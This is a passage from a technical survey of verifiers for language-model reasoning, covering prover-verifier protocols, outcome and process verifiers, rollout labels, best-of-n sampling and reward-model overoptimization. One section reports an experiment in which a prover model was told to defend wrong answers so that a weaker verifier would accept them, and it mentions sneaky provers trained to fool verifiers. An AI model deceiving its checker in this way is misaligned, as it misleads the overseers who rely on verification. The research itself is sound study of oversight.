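"Accuracy on the rest" is how often the prover's final answer was right on questions where the system would have abstained. The Gemini prover with the Flash-Lite verifier was right on 97.3% of the questions it answered, but the verifier contributed little, because nine in ten of the withheld answers were also right.

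In a simpler method, the researchers sampled eight solutions from Sonnet 4.6 and gave an answer only when all eight agreed. This answered 72% of the questions with 91.5% accuracy. Both figures are higher than those of the stricter Sonnet and Haiku protocol, but the method used slightly more calls. The two methods caught different errors. On 12 questions all eight samples agreed on a wrong answer, and the verifier withheld approval on 8 of them. Answering only when both methods approved gave 96.3% accuracy on 54% of the questions.

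The protocol failed when the verifier knew too little. On 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, Sonnet 4.6 was right on 15.2% of the answers that Haiku 4.5 accepted unchanged and on about 22% of the others. Zhang and colleagues later calculated that this difference could be due to chance, but acceptance clearly wasn't a sign of a correct answer. With GPT-5.5 as the prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, the system answered 52% of the questions with 59.0% accuracy, compared with 31.0% on the rest.

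Sedoc and colleagues suggest that a vanishing difference in accuracy between accepted and withheld answers can warn users, without ground-truth labels, that the task exceeds the verifier's ability. But calculating that difference requires knowing which answers were correct, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. On questions with unknown answers, a user would see only which answers were accepted and which were withheld. The operating point also isn't stable, as the later paper reports 93.5% accuracy on 55% of the GPQA questions for Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, rather than 84.2% on 77%.

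Neither paper claims soundness for this protocol, and the design assumes that the prover honestly defends its best answer. Zhang and colleagues broke that assumption by giving Sonnet 4.6 the correct answer to each GPQA question and telling it to defend a wrong one. Haiku 4.5, the verifier, accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers. It accepted 18 when the prover was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, though the increase could be due to chance.

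In the ordinary runs, Haiku accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 honest mistakes (15%), a higher rate than for the deliberate lies. This is probably because honest mistakes cluster on hard questions, where the verifier is also weak, while the lies covered every question, including easy ones. The 6% and 9% rates for lies are therefore weak evidence of how Haiku would do against lies on hard questions, and even weaker evidence of how it would do against a prover that had trained against it for thousands of updates, as the sneaky provers in Kirchner and colleagues' game did.

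### When a person asks the questions

Zhang and colleagues also worked out what a human questioner would need for a guarantee. In their main example, a language model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists every requirement, for example that no speaker is in two sessions at once. The organiser then repeatedly picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. The organiser rejects the schedule if any check fails.

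Let q be the highest chance that a check passes a false claim when the person carries it out correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that the person does so. In the worst case, every botched check passes. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

and passes n checks with probability at most q̄ⁿ. The person accepts once this number falls to a chosen limit δ, such as 5%. The probability of ever accepting a false claim is then at most δ, however the model adapts its answers. A true claim can also fail, because the model may give an inadequate answer or the person may make a mistake. If an honest model answers each question adequately with probability at least a, the person accepts a true claim with probability at least (ac)ⁿ. Extra checks therefore improve soundness at the expense of completeness.

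Random questioning works well only when each question has a good chance of exposing an error. For a schedule with 100 requirements, a random check misses a single conflict 99% of the time, so q = 0.99. If the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly, q̄ is 0.991 and it takes 332 passed checks to reach the 5% limit. After that many checks, the guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule is practically zero, even if the model's answers are perfect. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and would miss a conflict at most 1% of the time.

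Checking a matrix product is a better case. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two large ones by hand is slow. To check the claim that A × B = C, the reviewer can pick a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. If C is wrong, the results differ at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compared five such checks with one direct multiplication, with the same total effort for each method. The chance of accepting a wrong product was at most 3.3% for the five checks and at most 6.2% for direct multiplication, because of possible human slips, so only the five checks met a 5% target. This result depends on an assumed figure for how mentally demanding the multiplication is. When the researchers halved that figure, direct multiplication also met the target.

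People can ask follow-up questions about anything suspicious, but those questions don't automatically count as evidence, because the model's answers may have steered the person away from the error. The researchers therefore fix in advance the probability that each round uses a random check from the full list, and calculate the evidence as if the other questions caught no errors.

The value of c is the hardest of these numbers to justify. It has to hold at every point in the conversation, including when a model gives accurate answers in a form that makes mistakes more likely. An average success rate from a group of volunteers wouldn't establish that, and Zhang and colleagues tested no human reviewers. The matrix check doesn't show that conversation helps, since a reviewer could apply it to a finished result without asking the model anything. To separate the effect of conversation from that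 of dividing the claim into smaller checks, Zhang and colleagues propose comparing a single check of the whole claim, smaller checks with all the evidence provided in advance, and the same smaller checks with evidence supplied on request.

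## How learned verifiers are trained

In the prover-verifier game, the verifier trains on solutions that a sneaky prover wrote to fool it. Most learned verifiers instead train on solutions from an ordinary generator, with each solution or step labeled correct or incorrect. The verifier learns to predict these labels, so any flaws in how researchers produce them carry over to the verifier.

### Outcome verifiers

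An outcome verifier reads a problem and a finished solution and gives the probability that the solution is correct. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained one on GSM8K, their new set of 8,500 grade-school problems. The method had three steps:

1. Train a generator on human-written solutions, for two passes through the data.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem and label each one by whether its final answer matches the known answer.
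3. Train the verifier on the labelled solutions for one pass.

Generating about 100 solutions for each of some 7,500 training problems gives about 750,000 labelled solutions without anyone having to read them. The generator trains for only two passes over the problems because its solutions become too similar after that, and the verifier must be trained on varied correct and incorrect solutions.

After every token, the verifier estimates the chance that the solution's final answer will be right. Cobbe and colleagues also tried a verifier that predicted only at the end, but it soon overfitted, improving on the training data but not on new problems. They suspect that predicting throughout makes the model judge the reasoning rather than memorise each problem's answer. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, removed most of the difference between the two verifiers.

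In experiments by Cobbe and colleagues, a 6-billion-parameter generator slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once, when a verifier of the generator's size chose among 100 of its solutions. A small verifier also worked well with a much larger generator, and they took this as a hint that verifiers often rely on coarse heuristics and don't check solutions thoroughly.

### Wrong arguments with the right label

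In one GSM8K problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. Each person gets 4 × 2 × 12 ÷ 16 = 6 cookies. Suppose the generator instead adds 4 and 2 to get 6. This leaves out the dozens and the 16 people, but the program labels the solution correct because the answer matches. Cobbe and colleagues' loss is the squared difference between the verifier's prediction and the label. The loss is 0.81 if the verifier gives this solution a 0.1 probability of being correct and 0.01 if it gives 0.9, so training pushes the verifier to accept the bad reasoning.

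One lucky answer does little harm, because adding the numbers gives the wrong answer to most problems and the verifier is also trained on those failures. Flawed reasoning is more harmful when it often reaches the right answer. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had experts check solutions by twelve open models. Among solutions with the right final answer, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on the competition problems in MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets that include olympiad problems. On the hardest set, about half of the "correct" labels from an answer check would go to flawed solutions. Current models may have different rates, but the share rose with difficulty for every model in the study.

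Outcome verifiers can learn something about reasoning even from labels that only mark whether the final answer is right. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) tested an outcome verifier on GSM8K solutions. Its predictions agreed with the outcome labels 77% of the time and with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, although it had never trained on those judgments. An outcome label on an early step depends on text the verifier hasn't seen yet, which could explain some of the difference, but the researchers found much the same on the final step alone. They suspect that the model finds it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. They also warn that this may not hold in subjects where bad reasoning more often reaches the right answer.

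### Human labels for each step

A process verifier gives a score after each step. To train one, Uesato and colleagues showed people a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. A step was a major mistake if it was incorrect, or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right solution. The researchers labeled every step before the mistake "correct", and the mistake itself and all later steps "incorrect". This produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

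The process verifier took more work to train but did little better than the outcome verifier on GSM8K. When the verifiers helped to choose among 96 solutions, the final answer was wrong 14.8% of the time with the outcome verifier and 14.1% with the process verifier. Majority voting, which takes the most common final answer and needs no verifier, was wrong 22.3% of the time. Among solutions with the right final answer, 4.4% had a flawed step with the outcome verifier and 3.5% with the process verifier, a difference well within the disagreement between the human raters.

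*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) repeated the comparison with models based on GPT-4, harder problems and far more labels. Its dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. People marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the data they stopped at the first negative step. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step seven, an outcome label shows only that the solution failed. Step labels also show that the first six steps were sound and the seventh was wrong, so the verifier doesn't have to infer where the error is.

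The researchers mostly chose to label wrong solutions that their current process verifier rated highly, since each one exposed a mistake in that verifier. The prover-verifier game also uses deceptive solutions to expose mistakes, but the researchers did not train their generator to produce them. In a smaller simulation, this method made each label about 2.6 times as useful as choosing solutions at random.

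On 500 test problems, the process verifier picked a correct solution for 78.2%, choosing among 1,860 samples per problem. The outcome verifier did only slightly better than majority voting. This comparison isn't clean, because the two verifiers trained on different solutions, and the outcome verifier had over ten times as many. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled version, using the large process verifier in place of human labellers. They trained small verifiers on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

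- a label for each step, from the large verifier
- one label for the whole solution, from the large verifier, which counted a solution as correct only if every step passed
- one label for the whole solution, from checking the final answer

Step labels gave the best verifier at every dataset size. The large verifier supplied both the step labels and the whole-solution labels, so the gap between them shows the value of locating the error. Its whole-solution labels also beat answer checking, and that gap is roughly the harm done by rewarding correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. The large verifier makes mistakes, so the ranking of the three kinds of label is more reliable than the sizes of the gaps. The experiment also helps reconcile the two studies, because a small set of step labels did about as well as a large set of outcome labels, which is what Uesato and colleagues had seen.

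A process verifier trained on human labels can still accept plausible errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The generator counted five favourable outcomes out of 30 and answered 1/6. The counting step reads naturally, and the verifier accepted it. But when Bob draws, his bag has two balls of the colour that Alice moved, so there are ten favourable outcomes and the answer is 1/3.

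The labels also measure more than validity. Lightman and colleagues' labellers marked a step as positive only if it was correct, easy to verify and a move towards the solution. Under the labelling rules of *VersaPRM* (2025), a process verifier for several subjects, a correct step is bad if checking it takes extensive effort, and a step in a direction that fails can be good if it was reasonable to try. Two process verifiers may therefore disagree about a step because their labellers used different criteria.

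### Labels from rollouts

Step labels from experts are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces the experts with a model. For each step, this model, called the completer, continues the solution from the end of that step eight times. A program then counts how many of these continuations, called rollouts, reach the known answer. If six do, the step's soft label is 6/8 = 0.75. The hard label is 1 if at least one rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise, so this step's hard label is 1.

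With only eight rollouts, 0.75 is a rough estimate. A step with a true success rate of 0.5 would give six or more successes about 14% of the time.

More rollouts would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be an estimate of the chance of later success. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates this quantity, the value of a partial solution, from the reward for a single step. A false step can have a higher value than a valid one. Suppose a solution to the cookie problem begins "4 × 2 = 8 dozen, which is 80 cookies". If six of eight rollouts correct the 80 to 96 and finish with 6, while the other two divide 80 by 16 and answer 5, the false step gets 0.75. Suppose another solution begins with the valid step "each person gets 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5 dozen". If six of eight rollouts fail to convert dozens to cookies and answer 0.5, this step gets only 0.25. A better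 completer would give it a higher label, although the step would be the same.

Hard labels are also more likely to mark a false step as correct when more rollouts are used. If the completer has a 20% chance of recovering from a false step on each attempt, at least one rollout succeeds 59% of the time with four rollouts, 83% with eight and 97% with sixteen. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they checked 160 steps by hand. Hard labels from four rollouts were right for 86% of the steps. With more rollouts, hard labels became less accurate and soft labels moved closer to the human ones. The team still trained its verifier on hard labels, which were simpler to use, and found no substantial difference in the result.

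For a generator based on Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the resulting process verifier picked a correct solution to 44.5% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for an outcome verifier. In one of the paper's examples, the process verifier selected a solution with the right answer but missed an error in it. The problem concerns a sequence that starts at 18 and changes by a fixed amount d at each term. As printed, the selected solution gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30d instead of 108 + 15d, and the process verifier scored that step 0.85. The outcome verifier preferred a wrong solution, scoring it 0.84 against 0.73 for the one with the right answer. The process verifier gave several steps of the wrong solution scores of 0.53 or less.

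The verifier's advantage over majority voting also depended on using the generator it had trained with. Before reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter generator solved 37.3% of the MATH problems with the process verifier and 35.1% with majority voting. After reinforcement learning, the improved generator solved 41.1% with the same verifier and 42.3% with majority voting. Wang and colleagues think the verifier was no longer strong enough for it. A small verifier also did worse than majority voting when paired with a 70-billion-parameter generator, which qualifies Cobbe and colleagues' more encouraging result with small verifiers.

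Rollouts also use a lot of computation, since running eight for every step of a six-step solution means up to 48 continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), from Google DeepMind, describes both human labels and rollouts at every step as too resource-intensive to scale, and reports a more efficient automatic method that produced over 1.5 million step labels. More recently, researchers have looked for labels that don't depend on whether a completer happens to reach the right answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a line of research that trains step verifiers with labels from formal verification tools. Those labels reflect whether a step is valid, but the method requires steps that a formal tool can read.

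### From step scores to one score

To compare whole solutions, a process verifier's step scores have to become a single number. The usual choices are the lowest score, the product of all the scores and the last score. They can favour different solutions, as in this invented case:

| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 at each of eight steps | **0.95** | 0.66 | 0.95 |
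| B | 0.99, 0.80, 0.97 | 0.80 | **0.77** | 0.97 |
| C | 0.99, 0.40, 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.39 | **0.99** |

The product penalises A for its length, although none of its steps looks doubtful. The last score ignores the weak step in C.

The appropriate rule for combining step scores depends on the labels. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Lightman and colleagues use the product, as does *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025). If each score is the probability that everything so far is correct, as with Uesato and colleagues' labels, the last score already covers all the steps, and multiplying would count early uncertainty repeatedly. With rollout labels, the last score estimates whether the final answer is right, so using it alone turns the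 process verifier back into an outcome verifier. Wang and colleagues take the minimum, so the result still reflects the lowest-scoring step.

The choice between the product and the minimum may matter little in practice. When Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as good, they got 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. When they counted neutral steps as bad, they got 77.4% with the product and 77.8% with the minimum. These scores differ by at most four problems on the 500-problem test.

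### Verifiers that write an analysis

The verifiers described so far score a solution without first writing an analysis. Lightman and colleagues' process verifier, for example, scores all the steps in a single pass through the network. A generative verifier writes an analysis before giving its score, such as by redoing a calculation or testing a claim on a small case. Each token it writes takes another pass and can build on earlier tokens, so the verifier can carry out checks that don't fit into a single pass. *PRO-Step* (2026) credits GenPRM, a 2025 model, with bringing this approach to process verifiers, and notes that the written rationale also identifies the error. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* uses "generative" more loosely, for a verifier that only predicts a token for "no error".

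Training a verifier requires labels for its verdicts but not necessarily for its analysis. The critic in *SPC*, for instance, was rewarded when its final judgment of a step was right. But a verifier can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, just as a solver can reach the right answer by luck. The proof-checking results in *AdvancedMathBench* suggest that such verdicts are common, since GPT-5.5 did much worse when rejections counted only if their reasons were right.

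Because the analysis is a random sample, the same verifier may find an error on one attempt and miss it on the next. The usual remedy is to sample k analyses and average their scores:

s̄ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k) / k

If the analyses are independent, the variance of this average is 1/k of the variance of a single score. But the average converges to the verifier's expected score for the solution, which may be wrong. Suppose each analysis either accepts or rejects, and the verifier rejects a solution when most analyses do. If each analysis has a 70% chance of catching a certain error, a majority of five catches it 84% of the time. If each has only a 30% chance, a majority of five catches it 16% of the time, so averaging makes the verifier worse at catching that error. Requiring all five to accept would catch the harder error 83% of the time but would also reject many correct solutions, as with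 the unanimous checker in *AdvancedMathBench*.

Eight analyses of 1,000 tokens each use about as many tokens as 27 more solutions of 300 tokens each, so a user with a fixed token budget has to choose between them.

### Finding the first wrong step

A verifier can be good at ranking solutions without knowing where they go wrong. ProcessBench tests whether verifiers can locate errors, using 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each solution, the verifier has to identify the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. The benchmark ignores steps after the first error because it's unclear whether a valid deduction from a false premise is correct.

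The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with an error and one on solutions without:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A verifier that locates half of the errors and accepts 90% of the correct solutions gets a harmonic mean of 64%, below the ordinary average of 70%. A verifier that accepts every solution scores zero because it locates no errors.

Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics supplied the answers with the help of reference solutions. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three experts agreed, adding up to two more experts when the first three didn't. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, so the benchmark leaves out many of the cases where the location of the error is open to dispute. Even among the flawed solutions they kept, the first three experts agreed on only 48% in the hardest set.

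In the original ProcessBench tests in 2024, existing open process verifiers, most of them trained on rollout labels or something similar, did poorly outside GSM8K and MATH. General language models prompted to criticise each step did better, as did a process verifier that the researchers trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues had found the opposite in 2023, when a verifier trained on their rollout labels chose solutions better than one trained on PRM800K. Their verifier had the advantage of training on four times as many solutions, which were also like those it had to judge. But the tasks also differ, since a verifier that predicts eventual success can choose well without locating a mistake, and ProcessBench doesn't score how well a verifier chooses solutions.

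Later training methods, such as the one used for the critic in *SPC*, have raised scores on the benchmark. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tests a method that estimates after each step whether the reasoning is still valid and reports the first step where the estimate drops below 0.5. This method beat an ordinary process verifier trained in the same set-up by 9.2%. It also beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, an existing process verifier, by 4.2% on the MATH problems, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM had the best overall result, helped by additional large-scale step labels. A verifier trained on pseudo-labels, which are automatic guesses at the step labels, scored very low. Good step labels still seem to matter for this task, despite years of research into doing without them.

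ProcessBench is also becoming outdated. Its solutions come from 2024 open models and rarely exceed 15 steps. Tests on whole proofs, such as *AdvancedMathBench*, are now better for assessing the strongest models.

### Beyond mathematics

Lightman and colleagues also tried their verifiers on recent American school exams and mathematics competitions, choosing among 100 solutions to each question:

| Test | Questions | Outcome verifier | Process verifier | Majority voting |
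|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The process verifier came first on every test, including the physics and chemistry exams. The outcome verifier did slightly better than majority voting overall, but only because of the AMC competitions; it did worse on all three AP exams. The physics and chemistry questions involve a lot of calculation, so these results don't show whether a mathematics verifier could judge a medical diagnosis or a historical argument.

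Since then, researchers have mostly built new verifiers for new subjects instead of relying on transfer. VersaPRM trains on synthetic reasoning from several domains. *BioPRM* (2026) presents a verifier for biological lab protocols that judges each step, names the type of error and gives a separate verdict on the whole protocol. It also cites similar verifiers for science and medicine. *PRO-Step* trains a generative verifier for systems that look up documents while they reason. A reasoning step can be logically valid but unsupported by the documents, so the verifier has to check logic and evidence separately. These projects show that step-by-step checking can be adapted to other fields with new data for each one, but not that a verifier trained on mathematics would work there unchanged.

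Labels are also harder to get outside mathematics. When a model acts as an agent, such as by browsing the web or operating software, it's often unclear whether a single action was correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that researchers then estimate an action's quality from how the task turned out. Rollout labels work the same way and share the same weakness, which is that a careless action that happened to do no harm looks like a good one.

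## Best-of-n: sampling many solutions and keeping one

Best-of-n is the simplest way to select a solution with a verifier. The model samples n independent solutions to a problem, and the user gets the one the verifier scores highest. The method fails if none of the n solutions is correct, or if the verifier scores a wrong solution above every correct one.

### Coverage

Coverage is the chance that at least one of the n solutions is correct. If the generator solves a problem at rate p, then

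coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.2, coverage is 59% for 4 samples and 97% for 16. With p = 0.02, coverage is only 28% for 16 samples, and reaching 95% takes about 150 samples.

The formula holds for a single problem, but applying it to an average solve rate can give a figure that is much too high. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older open model with an average solve rate of 27% on 128 problems from MATH. Ten samples would cover 96% of the problems if all were equally hard, but they actually cover 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them. Models also tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the benefit of adding a second model. Mixing samples from Llama and Gemma-7B gained 1.6 percentage points, whereas the gain would have been 5 points if the two models had failed independently.

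Coverage can still grow over many samples. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and found that the logarithm of coverage c often followed a power law in the number of samples n, c ≈ exp(a·nᵇ), with constants a and b fitted to each model and task. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, an open model fixed 15.9% with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. An issue counted as fixed if any attempt passed the benchmark's tests, so someone with a new bug would need equally good tests to get the same benefit.

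Without such tests, most of the gain disappeared. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% of the MATH problems at least once with 100 samples and 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to pick out the correct answers by majority vote, by a reward model's highest score, and by a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any method was from 40.50% to 41.41%. At least on easier problems, most correct answers were not lucky guesses. When the researchers read 105 grade-school solutions with correct answers, over 90% had sound reasoning.

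### The ceiling from false acceptances

A verifier that only accepts or rejects makes the second limit easy to calculate. Suppose it accepts a share t of correct solutions and a share f of wrong ones, and the user gets a random pick from the accepted solutions. A sample is both correct and accepted with probability a = tp, and it is accepted at all with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). Iyengar proves that the user gets a correct solution with probability

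(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

The first factor is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, which doesn't depend on n. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the n solutions, which approaches 1 as n grows. The table assumes that the verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions.

| Solve rate | Wrong solutions accepted | Coverage, n = 16 | Success, n = 16 | Ceiling at any n |
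|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 97% | 69% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 97% | 89% | 92% |
| 0.02 | 10% | 28% | 13% | 16% |
| 0.02 | 2% | 28% | 22% | 48% |

The ceiling follows from the odds that an accepted solution is correct. At p = 0.2, the generator writes one correct solution for every four wrong ones. The verifier accepts correct solutions nine times as often as wrong ones, so the odds after acceptance are 9 to 4, or 69%. At p = 0.02, there are 49 wrong solutions for each correct one, and the odds after acceptance are only 9 to 49, or about 16%. False acceptances therefore reduce accuracy most on hard problems, where repeated sampling is most needed.

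Mistaken rejections matter much less when sampling takes little compute, because the generator can write another correct solution. Accepting every correct solution, rather than 90% of them, would raise the first ceiling only from 69% to 71%. A stricter verifier that accepts 45% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones would raise the same ceiling to 85%.

When there are few samples, a strict filter can reduce the number of problems solved. Iyengar tested a language model that judged patches from a coding agent. With one attempt per issue, submitting every patch fixed 32.5% of issues, but submitting only those the judge rated above 0.5 fixed 25.1%, because the agent had no second attempt when the judge rejected a good patch. The best results came from using no filter with one attempt, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

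Having several judges vote can also reduce false acceptances, but only if their mistakes differ. For large n, a vote lowers the ceiling if it increases the acceptance rate of wrong solutions relative to that of correct ones. On problems from MATH, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Replacing one judge call with a majority vote of nine raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, leaving the success rate almost unchanged. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same vote cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate by 3.3 points at n = 16.

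### Weaker generators and costly mistakes

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found the same kind of ceiling in programming. Models could keep trying an exercise until a program passed a short set of tests, and a much longer set then determined whether the program was right. Weaker models' passing programs failed the longer tests more often. For some models, a program that passed the short tests was less likely to be right than GPT-4o's first attempt, so no amount of resampling would have raised their accuracy to GPT-4o's single-attempt level.

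Iyengar seems to find the opposite, since the share of wrong programs that pass the short tests rises with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The two results are compatible because a strong model writes few wrong programs. If every correct program passes, about 3% of passing programs are wrong for a model that is right 90% of the time and whose wrong programs pass 31% of the time. The figure is 12% for a model that is right 10% of the time and whose wrong programs pass 1.5% of the time. Anyone who changes the generator has to measure the verifier's error rates again.

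Stroebl and colleagues also considered what happens when a wrong answer does harm. They gave 1 point for a correct program, deducted points for a wrong one that passed, and gave 0 points if no program passed. Even when computation was free, the best limit on attempts was often below 10 and sometimes zero.

A mixture of easy and hard problems can produce this result. Suppose half the problems have p = 0.2 and half have p = 0.02, the verifier accepts 90% of correct and 10% of wrong solutions, and a right answer earns one point while a wrong one loses one. The first attempt gains an average of 0.10 points on an easy problem and loses 0.08 on a hard one. The verifier tends to accept an answer sooner on easy problems, so hard problems make up a growing share of those still open. By the third attempt, the expected loss on the hard problems outweighs the expected gain on the easy ones, so the best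 policy is to give up after two.

### Taking the highest score

Learned verifiers usually give a score, and picking the highest one favours solutions whose score is too high. In the simplest model, the score is the solution's true quality plus independent random error. If both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 16 scores is on average 2.5 above the mean, but only half of that comes from quality. The chosen solution is therefore on average 1.25 better than a typical one, while a perfect verifier would pick one that is on average 1.77 better.

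In this model, true quality still rises with every increase in n. However, it can fall if the verifier gives a rare kind of wrong solution an extremely high score. Suppose 20% of samples are correct, and one in 1,000 is a wrong solution that the verifier scores above everything else. The verifier scores all other wrong solutions below the correct ones. Best-of-n then succeeds with probability 0.999ⁿ − 0.799ⁿ, which is 96% at n = 16 and peaks at 97% around n = 24. It falls to 90% at n = 100 and 37% at n = 1,000. An ordinary accuracy test might never include the rare solution, but a large enough sample almost certainly will.

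For large n, the result therefore depends on how often the very highest scores belong to correct solutions. Iyengar compared choosing the solution with the highest combined score from a set of verifiers with picking among solutions that language-model judges accepted. Choosing by score did better on the MATH problems (86–93% against about 81%) but worse on GPQA (about 43% against 46–49% for a single judge call).

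### Distance and overoptimization

KL divergence, introduced earlier as a measure of how far training moves a model, also measures how far best-of-n moves the output from what the generator normally writes. Rank all possible solutions from worst to best on a scale u from 0 to 1, and suppose that no two have the same score. A single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The best of n falls at u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 samples all have to fall below it. Averaging the logarithm of this density over the chosen solutions gives

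KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats (about 2.65 bits). A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. The distance grows slowly with n, to 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

Many papers treated the formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. If a generator has just two outputs, each with probability ½, best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula, however, grows without limit as n increases. The bound is nearly exact when the generator is unlikely to write the same output twice in n samples, as with long solutions whose wording varies.

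In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quality changes with this distance. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences between pairs of responses. They then selected responses by the proxy's score and used the large model's score to measure their quality.

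Both scores rose at first. With more selection, the proxy's score kept rising while the large model's score fell, which is overoptimization. For best-of-n, the large model's score followed

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

R is the improvement over the generator's average response, α describes how quickly quality rises at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. R peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. For example, if quality peaked at n = 16, the gain would fall to zero at about n = 4,200. Gao and colleagues chose this formula based on results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment up to n = 60,000.

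Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger generator started better and gained less from selection, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller generator's. Reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence for a similar improvement, so the same KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimization in reinforcement learning and best-of-n.

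The large reward model has flaws of its own, and this set-up can't reveal errors that it shares with the proxies. The responses were also to general instructions, so the constants don't carry over to mathematics. A later study of the same question, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the preferences of a 70-billion-parameter model. It found that performance grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of training comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K passes log M, further search doesn't help without more data, and raising that limit takes a lot more data because it grows only with the logarithm of M.

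### Counting votes

Because majority voting only counts final answers, it can succeed even if most samples are wrong, provided that the wrong ones disagree. Let p₁ be the probability of the correct answer and p₂, p₃ and so on those of its rivals. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) shows that the vote picks the correct answer with probability at least

1 − Σ exp(−n(√p₁ − √pₖ)²)

where the sum runs over the rivals. If the correct answer has probability 0.4 and three wrong answers have 0.2 each, 100 samples find it at least 90% of the time. If the probabilities are reversed, so that a wrong answer has 0.4 and the correct one 0.2, the vote is right at most 3% of the time, and more samples only make it worse.

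A weighted vote adds up the verifier's scores for each final answer. The three methods can all disagree, as with these ten invented solutions to one problem:

| Final answer | Number of solutions | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 0.3 each | 1.5 |
| 15 | 3 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 | **2.3** |
| 40 | 2 | **0.95**, 0.1 | 1.05 |

Majority voting returns 12, the weighted vote returns 15, and best-of-n returns 40. A single inflated score affects the weighted vote less than it affects best-of-n, and the weighted vote can still reject a common wrong answer if the verifier gives it low scores.

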